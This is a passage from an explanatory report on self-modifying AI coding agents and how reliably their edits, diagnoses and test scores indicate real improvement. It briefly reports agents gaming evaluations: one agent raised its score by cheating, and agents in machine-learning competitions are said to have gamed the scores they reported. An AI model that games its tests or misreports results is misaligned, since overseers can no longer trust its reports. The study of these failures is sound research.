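| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

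The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. When the initial agent made all the edits, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11, so well over half of the improvement came from an ordinary agent trying many edits.

Even that smaller part is uncertain, because the versions didn't have equal budgets. All of them ran for 80 rounds, but the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. With another $12,000, each of those two versions could have tried many more edits. Zhang and colleagues answered that an expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls. The gains of the version with a fixed editor did taper off early, which supports their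 answer but doesn't replace a comparison at equal cost.

### Better agents or better-adapted agents?

A scaffold might improve only because it compensates for the weaknesses of one particular model. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running the initial agent and the best one with other models. The search on SWE-bench had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the best agent also scored much higher than the initial one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59.5% versus 19.0%) and OpenAI's o3-mini (33.0% versus 23.0%).

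The Polyglot agent did much worse in the same test. The search had evaluated its agents using o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 33.3% and the initial one 32.0%, and the gain was just as small with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the initial agent raised the score by slightly more than 80 rounds of self-modification did.

The agents also did better on the benchmark they hadn't trained on. The agent trained on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from the initial agent's 14.2%. The agent trained on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the initial agent's 20.0%. Some of the improvement was therefore general, but its size depended heavily on the model and the tasks.

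The search never altered any model's weights. The agents also couldn't change how the system chose parents, what it kept in the archive or how it tested candidates. In this sense, the Darwin Gödel Machine is much more limited than the Gödel machine it is named after. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best closed-source agents still scored higher. (In a separate experiment, an agent also raised its score by cheating, which a later section covers.)

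### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that scores well will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found it weak. In finished searches, they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. With the scores the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none.

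This is plausible because an agent can score well by using a trick that leaves little room for further improvement. Another agent might gain nothing at first from a new feature, such as a better record of its past attempts, but its successors might use the feature to improve.

Wang and colleagues therefore judged agents by lineage. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the results of its entire clade:

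estimated productivity = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants 10 of 40. Agent B has solved 8 of 20, and its descendants 26 of 40. A has the better score, but its clade (A and its descendants together) has solved 37% of its tasks, compared with 57% for B's clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually choose B as the next parent.

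For each clade, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that the results so far make plausible, and picks the clade with the highest draw. An estimate from a few tasks may be far off, so the range is wide for a clade with few results, and a new clade is sometimes picked even when its estimate isn't the highest. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents.

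Wang and colleagues' clade-based estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the success of later descendants on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of this calculation, because otherwise the estimate would have included part of the result it was meant to predict.

Three systems then received the same initial agent and 800 tests. The third, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues, also uses benchmark scores to choose which agents to modify.

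| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in time is more impressive than the difference in scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot, though some of this came from running tests in parallel more efficiently, which is unrelated to clades. The scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks represent 34 and 32 solved tasks, and a gap of two tasks could easily be luck.

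A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. It raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the improved agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, leaving out the 93 already used in the search. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. It solved just one more task than SWE-agent, so the search had produced an agent roughly as good as one designed by skilled engineers, on a type of task they had been working on for some time.

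Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true productivity of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assumed, among other things, that only the final agent's score matters, that the system can repeat its tests, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The original Gödel machine had to deal with the difficulties that these assumptions remove. The real system can only estimate productivity from past results, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular choice is right.

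### Letting the agent edit how it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step in which o1 diagnoses failures specifically for programming. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at making the changes to its code that o1 then requests. But as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Hyperagents*, an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

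Their solution was to put two agents into one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The initial meta agent is told little more than to modify any part of the code. The system still keeps an archive.

They tried it on programming, where it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and on two very different tasks. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. During the search the robot had to walk, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

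| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The agents' ability to review papers improved less than the rise from 0 to 0.71 suggests. The initial agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, though the underlying model could already review papers to some extent. An agent that used the right format and guessed at random would be right about half the time if the set had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The hyperagents also did not do significantly better than the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task,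 though they did not need people to adapt them.

A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving itself. They took hyperagents that had trained on papers and robots and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The initial meta agent typically achieved nothing, while the trained meta agents produced graders that scored 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave a score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for only the task agent, so the useful part was what the system had learned about making changes. For example, the meta agents had written code during earlier runs to track their results and keep notes on what had worked.

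The advantage mostly disappeared with more time. When all parts could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience with improving made the early rounds more productive, but the gap did not grow afterward, as it should have if improvements compounded.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Their main experiments kept the models, tasks, scoring and method for choosing parents fixed. In a preliminary experiment, they let hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, but people still controlled the evaluation.

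### Searching for new networks and training methods

Researchers have also automated parts of the design of networks and training procedures, mostly with systems that improve something other than themselves.

In an influential 2017 paper, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used neural architecture search to design networks for recognising small photographs. Their program tried about 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at once. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly lower than that of the best comparable human design.

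Other searches change how a network learns. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Zhang and colleagues cite an optimiser that Metz and colleagues developed in 2021, which is itself a neural network. Because it helps to train itself, it comes closer to self-modification than architecture search does.

Language models have made it possible to search for improvements to ordinary training code. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose edits to a program and automatic tests score the results. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by about 1%. The gain is small, but Gemini models were speeding up the training of their own successors. Claude sped up the small training program described earlier through the same kind of loop.

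These searches work best when a computer can measure the result quickly and reliably. It is easy to time a program or count a network's errors, but much harder to tell whether a new training method will make a large model reason better. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that an open-ended search may stop after its first loop if the AI can't evaluate what it has developed.

Cost is the other obstacle. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 testing a coding agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, whereas each change to a training procedure may need its own training run. They imagined agents that rewrite the scripts used to train their own models, but left this for later because it would take too much computing power.

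## Does knowing why a change helps lead to better changes?

A system that can run thousands of quick tests can keep whatever works without knowing why. But when each test needs its own training run, the system has to choose its trials carefully, and knowing what is going wrong should help it choose. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to use such knowledge, since a reasoning model diagnoses one of the parent agent's failures before many of the edits. But the rise in scores doesn't show that these diagnoses helped. The edits might have been equally good if the model had read about some other failure, and selection among them might explain the rise.

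### Do edits fix the failures that prompted them?

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this with the system's public logs. The test works because the Darwin Gödel Machine picks at random which failed task to show the reasoning model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent has failed 40 tasks, the model sees one of them (the target), and the edited agent then solves 4 of the 40. If the choice of target made no difference to the edit, the target has a 4 in 40 chance of being among those solved. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of targets the edits should repair by luck. If a diagnosis helps to fix the failure it describes, the real number should be higher.

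The idea goes back to 1943, when Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus, or mutate anyway and survive if they happen to be resistant.

The logs contained 145 edits that allowed the comparison. Twelve repaired their target, compared with about 16.4 expected by chance. The edits repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.2 percentage points against the target to 2.0 in its favour, so the data are consistent with no effect. The comparison would have detected a real advantage of 8 points about 89% of the time. Rong He also checked whether edits helped more with other tasks in the target's programming language or project, and found no clear sign that they did.

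Some of the proposals fit this result. Early in one run, three different failures from two projects all led to the suggestion to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That was a good idea, but many other failures would probably have prompted it too.

The test cannot detect the benefit of a good diagnosis when the edit removes a cause shared by every failure, because such an edit helps the target no more than the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine encourages such edits because it prompts for general improvements and never shows the failure to the agent that writes the code.

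Rong He made the point exact with a simple model in which each failure has one cause and each edit removes one cause. Suppose that edits can reach a share p of the failures, and that k equally common causes lie behind them. When the editor doesn't identify the target's cause, it removes one of the k causes at random. The model's formula then reduces to

expected advantage = a × s × p × (1 − 1/k).

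Here a is the chance that the editor identifies a cause within its reach, and s is the chance that removing the cause turns a failure into a success. With a single cause, the advantage is zero even if every diagnosis is right. The advantage is also small if most failures are outside the editor's reach. In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures showed obvious scaffold problems, such as an empty answer. If edits could fix only those, with five causes and a = s = 0.5, the advantage would be about 3.4 points, which the test would probably be unable to detect. Edits may well have been able to fix more failures than that, but the result is still stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

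### Edits that hurt about as often as they help

Individual edits in these runs helped little on average. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and the mean change in score was 1.1 points.

Rong He then simulated the search using edits whose true effects averaged zero. For the full system, he gave these effects a standard deviation of 6.4 points, his estimate for the real edits. He also copied the real runs' test noise, the share of edits that produced a working agent, and the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive.

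| Version | Best score in 2,000 simulated runs (median) | Middle 90% of simulated runs | Best real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Selection makes this possible because the archive keeps an agent that happens to gain 6 points, and the system tends to build on it. A lineage needs only five such steps to go from 20% to 50%. Without an archive, the gains and losses mostly cancel out.

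The simulation took its settings from the same runs it reproduced, so it shows only that selection among such edits would have been enough to produce those results, and other explanations remain possible. An average effect of zero also doesn't mean that the model's edits were uninformed. Typing random characters into an agent's code would almost always break it, whereas these edits often left a working agent that solved a somewhat different set of tasks.

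The system may also have done better when agents edited themselves because selection had more working agents to choose from. In the SWE-bench logs, 49% of self-editing attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the initial agent made every edit. The initial agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit became less like its own. Better agents didn't detectably make better edits.

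### When the right feedback helped

Rong He ran controlled experiments to test what would happen if the editor saw the failure directly, which the logs can't show. In the first, a small open model called Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of written instructions. The model then received one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

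The edits now repaired 52% of the failed questions they targeted, but only 27% of the other failures. However, the new instructions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 versions beat the original. Many of the rewrites changed a line that controlled the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space or gave answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. More lenient scoring removed about half of the loss.

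The result was different when the instructions contained planted errors. One bad rule required the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another required it to write counts in words. The model ignored a third bad rule. Edits fixed 61% of the failures they targeted and 24% of other failures, and raised the overall score by 5.4 points. This time, many failures had a common cause that an edit could remove.

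The second experiment followed an analysis plan written in advance, used separate test questions and stopped the editor from changing the answer format. It also made a stricter comparison, between how well the editor repaired a failure after seeing that failure and after seeing a similar one. For Qwen3-4B, seeing the failure itself raised the repair rate by 20 points. The gain for another small model, Phi-4-mini, was 7 points and not statistically significant. A third agent, which wrote programs to answer questions about a made-up shop, showed no gain.

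The table averages two kinds of edit, rewrites of everything and changes to one part.

| Failure shown to the editor | Qwen3-4B: targets repaired | Qwen3-4B: change on test questions | Shop agent: targets repaired | Shop agent: change on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 64% | +1.5 points | 35% | +7.8 points |
| A similar failure | 44% | +1.5 points | 36% | +8.0 points |
| An unrelated failure | 29% | +1.5 points | 12% | +5.9 points |

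For Qwen3-4B, more relevant feedback fixed more targets but made almost no difference on the test questions. The shop agent's result shows a limitation of the test. The agent's planted bugs, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders, affected many questions, so a similar failure was as informative as the target, while an unrelated one was much less useful.

Repairs carried over to test questions mainly when many failures shared a cause that the editor could fix. With Qwen3-4B's original instructions, the edits lowered test scores by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and eight rounds of editing barely changed the scores. When the instructions contained the rounding rule, eight rounds raised test scores by 13 to 15 points. GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, did about as well in both cases.

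Even unaltered, the shop agent had a common cause of errors. It regularly compared prices in dollars with prices in cents, and editing the right part of its code raised its test score by 9.8 points. However, that part was chosen using knowledge that a real editor wouldn't have. The location of the edit also mattered a great deal for Qwen3-4B. Even after seeing an unrelated failure, the editor repaired 65% of the test errors caused by the rounding rule when it could change only the arithmetic instructions, but 8% when it rewrote everything.

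### Diagnoses that missed the cause

The planted rules also provided a known cause against which to check the editor's written diagnoses. In the first experiment, 18 edits followed a failure caused by a planted rule, and none of the 18 diagnoses identified the rule as an error.

In five of the six rounding cases, the editor came close to identifying the cause. It wrote that the agent had rounded when nobody asked it to, and it restricted the rule, which fixed the problem. It did much worse in the 12 cases where the agent wrote counts as words, as the rule required, but the scoring program expected numerals ("5" rather than "five"). Five of those diagnoses didn't mention the rule and six said the agent had failed to follow it, so at least 11 of the 18 diagnoses missed the cause. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem, and two made the bad rule firmer.

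The sample is small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its author or an AI assistant classified the diagnoses. The editor also had instructions to keep the rules about answer format, though removing that restriction helped in only 1 of 11 cases. Larger models should diagnose such simple errors better. Still, a rule for adopting edits that required only a plausible rationale could have let through edits that strengthened the fault.

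### Better prompts from wrong answers

Larger models can also improve their instructions with faulty feedback. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular method in which a model criticises its answers, works out how its instructions should change, and rewrites them. The method's inventors compared the criticism to a gradient, the numerical signal that determines how training adjusts a network's weights. If the comparison were accurate, training on wrong answers should make the model worse.

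Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some trials they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with false ones, and the final scores didn't fall significantly on any of the three sets. Leaving the answers out did lower scores on the logic puzzles. The model also failed to learn the false answers after ten passes through the same questions. The researchers thought the method mostly taught the model general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within the length limit, which it can learn without knowing the right answer.

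The experiments may have missed smaller harms. The main comparisons used 30 trials for each setup and had about a 79% chance of detecting a large difference. Some others used only five trials and had a 12% chance.

One very successful set of instructions falsely told the model that the logic puzzles always have definite answers, although the correct answer is sometimes "unknown". Melcer and colleagues traced the advice to a model acting as critic, which had wrongly stated that a particular puzzle had a complete solution. The advice raised the score because the model had been giving up too often. Instructions based on correct feedback more accurately told the model to try several approaches before answering "unknown", but it often gave up anyway.

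### Tests with stronger models

In 2026 several groups tested what an AI needs to know to improve a scaffold or a training procedure. Many of the experiments varied the evidence available to the AI, which is different from testing whether the AI understood it.

Evidence about what happened during a task seems to help. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the scaffold of a system that classifies text. When the agent could read earlier versions' code, scores and full records of their work, its scaffolds reached a median accuracy of 50.0%. Without the full records, the median was 34.6%. With written summaries in place of the records, it was 34.9%, so the summaries barely helped. In *EMHO* (2026), a navigation agent scored 76.7 when the editor improving it had records of past attempts and earlier edits, and 63.3 when the editor had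 only the current scaffold and its score. Those figures come from the same tasks that guided the search, so they may overstate the benefit.

In other experiments, a diagnosis helped beyond what the raw evidence provided. *MemSteer* (2026) studies how to design an agent's memory. Giving the editor the evidence behind the correct answers helped only a little, while an explicit account of what had failed helped more. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes an agent that retrains a small model. Replacing its structured error analysis with a loose summary lowered the final average by 7.12 points, though over only two runs. One possible explanation for these results is that a summary helps when it identifies the stage that failed and does harm when it omits details an editor needs to find that stage.

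*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether feedback has to be correct. Its system keeps short records of past changes and whether each one helped or hurt. When the researchers shuffled the records of failures but kept their length the same, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 45% to 38%. The comparison isn't clean, because the full system also learned to switch the agent to a different language model, which accounted for a large part of its score. The records also describe which changes failed, but not why.

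The value of feedback also depends on the task. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) reports that showing the editor only failures raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7% on one mathematics benchmark but lowered it by 3.1 points on a set of science questions.

Asking the editor to predict the effects of a change is a stronger test of understanding. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) required these predictions from a system running on GPT-5.4. Each edit to the scaffold came with the evidence for it, a supposed cause, and lists of the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests checked both lists, and the system undid edits that hadn't worked. After ten rounds, the share of tasks solved on an 89-task benchmark had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%.

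The system's predictions of which tasks its edits would fix were right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. That comparison overstates the system's foresight, because the baseline appears to draw from all 89 tasks, and only a failing task can improve. About 30% of tasks were failing, so random picks among those would be right about 22% of the time, which is still below the system's rate. The system was much worse at predicting which tasks its edits would break. Its warnings were right 11.8% of the time, while random picks among working tasks would be right about 8% of the time, and it foresaw only one in nine of the tasks that broke.

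These results suggest that stronger models understand something about why their edits help, but not how much that understanding improves the edits. None of the experiments kept the editor, evidence and budget the same and varied only whether the editor had a correct explanation. Agents also rarely test their own explanations in a way that isolates the cause. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting together has observed a difference but hasn't tested its hypothesis about the cause.

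In one exception, from a run that Lee and colleagues describe, two different code changes lowered the score. The agent noticed that both came with a rewritten prompt, suspected that the prompt was the cause, and tested the code changes without it. It then moved to a safer kind of change, which produced the best scaffold of the run.

### Two improvements that worked without a good explanation

People have often adopted changes to neural networks before understanding them. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each value x inside the network, their method subtracts the batch's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then rescales the result with two learned numbers:

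y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training is slow because each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it learn, and that their method, batch normalisation, reduces this shift. With it, one of their networks reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. The method quickly became standard in image-recognition networks.

Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in their 2018 paper *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They added constantly changing random noise after the normalisation, which made the inputs shift more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained about as well as one with normal batch normalisation. They proposed instead that the method makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so larger training steps are safe.

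A rule that required a tested explanation would have delayed batch normalization, a very useful method, by three years, while one that required only a plausible explanation would have allowed it at once, for the wrong reason. But a wrong explanation can still suggest a good experiment, as this one did when it led Ioffe and Szegedy to try the method.

Noam Shazeer's 2020 paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* offered no theory at all. Most language models contain layers that multiply their input x by a matrix of weights, apply a simple function f, and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer tried gated layers, which compute

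(f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂,

where W, V and W₂ are matrices of weights and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. One half of the calculation can therefore turn parts of the other half up or down. With the number of weights held roughly equal, every gated version predicted missing text better than the standard layer. Shazeer wrote that he had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models later used gated layers of this kind.

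Both cases favour testing, but they are famous because the changes worked. Researchers remember far fewer of the unexplained changes that looked good in one experiment and failed in the next. The successful methods were also unusually well tested, since many independent groups tried them on different networks. A system that modifies itself after one round of tests has much less evidence.

### What a correct explanation adds

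The false advice about logic puzzles shows that a better test score may not reveal when a change will do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advice raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on puzzles with definite answers, but lowers it from 100% to 0% on those whose answer is "unknown". If 5% of the puzzles have the answer "unknown", the overall score rises from 62% to 76%. If half of them do, it falls from 80% to 40%. Someone who knows why the advice works can calculate that it stops helping once more than one puzzle in six has no definite answer, but the rise from 62% to 76% alone gives no reason to expect such a limit.

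Knowing how a change works can also be useful without fully understanding why it helps. Batch normalisation estimates a mean and a standard deviation from each batch, and these become unreliable when batches are very small. A designer could have predicted this weakness from the formula, whichever theory of why the method helps training was right. Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He confirmed in 2018 that batch normalisation performs badly with batches of two images, and proposed a method that doesn't depend on the batch.

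Explanations are most valuable when each trial takes a lot of computing time. In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that adjusts a small language model's training while it is in progress. Each trial takes hours on a cluster of graphics processors, and the system gets at most 16 trials. An AI agent examines the training curves, proposes an explanation for what has gone wrong and chooses new settings to correct it.

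In a chemistry task, for example, a measure of how far the model had drifted from its original behaviour jumped 16-fold, and the model's answers grew longer without getting better. The agent responded by making the penalty for drifting five times as large, and the score on the validation questions rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. Across four tasks, the system did 6% to 15% better in relative terms than a search through preset combinations of settings. This improvement can't all be credited to the diagnoses, because the system could also return to earlier points in training and branch off from there, which the preset search could not do.

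Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires metacognition, the ability to think about one's own learning. In their account, an agent needs to know what it can do and which ways of learning suit a task, use that knowledge to plan what to learn and how, and then judge whether the plan worked and change its approach if it didn't. In most current systems, people make these decisions in advance and build them into a fixed loop.

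They expect fixed loops to fail in two situations. One is when the agent moves to a new kind of task, because a method that works for mathematics may not teach a robot to handle objects. The other is when the agent outgrows the loop, for instance by becoming better at producing answers than at judging them. Their main example of progress is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and chooses its next task based on the skills it already has. It learned more than a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum, although its method of learning each skill never changed.

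The hyperagents described earlier also support this argument, since they did much better on unfamiliar kinds of tasks when they could rewrite the part of themselves that makes changes. But neither system shows that the agent has to understand why its changes work. Hyperagents might have found better ways of learning by trial and error, just as other agents find better tools. Reflection helps only if it is accurate, and Claude's false conclusion about the logic puzzles came from this kind of reflection.

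Designers could track how often an agent's diagnoses are right, as with other forecasts. Rong He recommends that they choose at random which failure the agent diagnoses, then record three things for each edit: whether it repaired that failure, how many of the parent's other failures it repaired, and how many correct answers it broke. Systems that already store the result of every task could do this with little extra work. The agent could then learn which kinds of problem it diagnoses well and rely on testing alone for the rest.

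## How much testing does it take to show that a change helps?

An agent whose explanations are unreliable has to rely on test scores, and a score from a few tasks can be mostly luck. The certificate for the new editing tool was based on a comparison of two versions on 200 new tasks, with a 5% limit on the chance of approving a useless change. That limit is reasonable for a single change, but a self-modifying system may test hundreds, and on average up to one in twenty of the useless ones would pass.

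### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose an AI system tests 20 changed versions of itself, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run, the same as the current version. If each attempts its own random sample of 60 tasks, the best of the 20 will typically score about 52%. A system that keeps that version will record a gain of about 12 points even though nothing has improved. With 200 tasks each, the best would still typically score between 46% and 47%.

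Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real:

real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in measuring them. If s is 2 points and e is 5, the share is 4/29, or about 14%. A candidate that scores 10 points above its batch's average can then be expected to be only about 1.4 points better than that average. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent, that candidate is probably worse than the incumbent too.

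Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The first rewrite often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. When the winner was chosen using 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead was real.

### Using the same test again

Most systems score every candidate on the same tasks because good tasks take a lot of work to write. A change that happens to suit those tasks then has an undeserved advantage in every later comparison.

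Hu and Tang measured the effect in a study whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance. With 16 reused questions, final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions, and with 256 they were 1 to 5 points higher. On one set of bank customers' queries, the 16-question runs showed an average gain of 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Running the first and last versions on 64 unused questions takes little compute. This check removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

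*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested similar models when no real improvement was available. The rule "keep it if the score went up" led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help on new questions. The weakest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw no such decline in their main study, so the rule leads more reliably to useless changes than to lower accuracy.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents that enter machine-learning competitions. When researchers chose each agent's final entry by its hidden test score instead of the validation score the agent had been using, the share of entries that won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the rise to reuse of the validation set and to agents gaming the scores they reported. Part of the rise probably also comes from the winner's curse, since researchers used the same test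 scores to choose the entries and to judge them.

Scores on large test sets stay much more reliable when the sets are reused. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents improve machine-learning models on eight tasks, with at least 5,000 validation examples for each. The agents saw only their validation scores, and results on unseen data kept pace with those scores throughout.

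This is because very little information about the test set reached the agents. In one version of the experiment, an agent learned only whether each new model had beaten its best so far, and it did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Suppose it makes at most 50 attempts and stops at its seventh improvement. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. That allows about 14 million possible sequences of answers, so the agent can have arrived at no more than that many different models. 5,000 examples are enough to measure all of these models at once to within 4.7 points, with 95% confidence. The same agents overfitted badly when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen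 data.

A bigger test also leaves fewer evaluations for trying new candidates. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares validation set sizes for GEPA, the prompt-improving program, when it is limited to 1,500 evaluations. GEPA could try about 7 candidates with 200 examples and about 13 with 100, and the smaller set gave better final results in all eight comparisons. Rough tests may therefore be best for searching, as long as the final decision about what to adopt is based on a more careful test.

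### Stopping early without cheating

An ordinary statistical test requires the tester to fix the number of tasks in advance. Someone who checks after every task and stops at the first good result will approve far too many useless changes.

ZayxShawn's test avoids this by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The tester starts with £1 and ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, the tester bets half the money on the candidate. The money grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if the incumbent wins, and the tester adopts the candidate if the total ever reaches £20. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. Steinhardt wanted to apply the same fact about gamblers to an AI's rewrites.

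In runs with one real improvement hidden among many useless edits, the test adopted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. But allowing the test to stop early also makes it harder to pass. The editing tool won 24 bets and lost 12, which would leave £4.11, so it would fail unless an early winning streak had already taken the total to £20.

The limit of one in twenty applies to each candidate separately. Over 100 useless candidates, the system might still adopt five.

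### A budget for false adoptions

*Statistical Gödel Machines* limits the risk over the system's whole life. Its procedure has five steps:

1. The system proposes changes and screens them on development data, which it can reuse freely.
2. It chooses a candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. It sets aside an error allowance αₖ for this test, the k-th, before seeing any results.
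4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. It records the result and continues from whichever version won. It never gets the allowance back, even if the test failed or crashed.

The allowances must add up to at most δ, the total risk the designers will accept. One choice that works is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

The proof is short. Let Hₖ mean that the k-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ that the system adopts it. A valid test ensures that if Hₖ is true, the chance of Aₖ is at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier. The chance that Hₖ and Aₖ are both true is therefore at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

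P(at least one false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

To see that the suggested allowances stay within the budget, write δ/[k(k + 1)] as δ/k − δ/(k + 1). The first K of them add up to

(δ − δ/2) + (δ/2 − δ/3) + … + (δ/K − δ/(K + 1)) = δ − δ/(K + 1),

which is less than δ however large K is. The tests don't have to be independent of one another, and the system can use everything it learned from earlier tests to design the next candidate.

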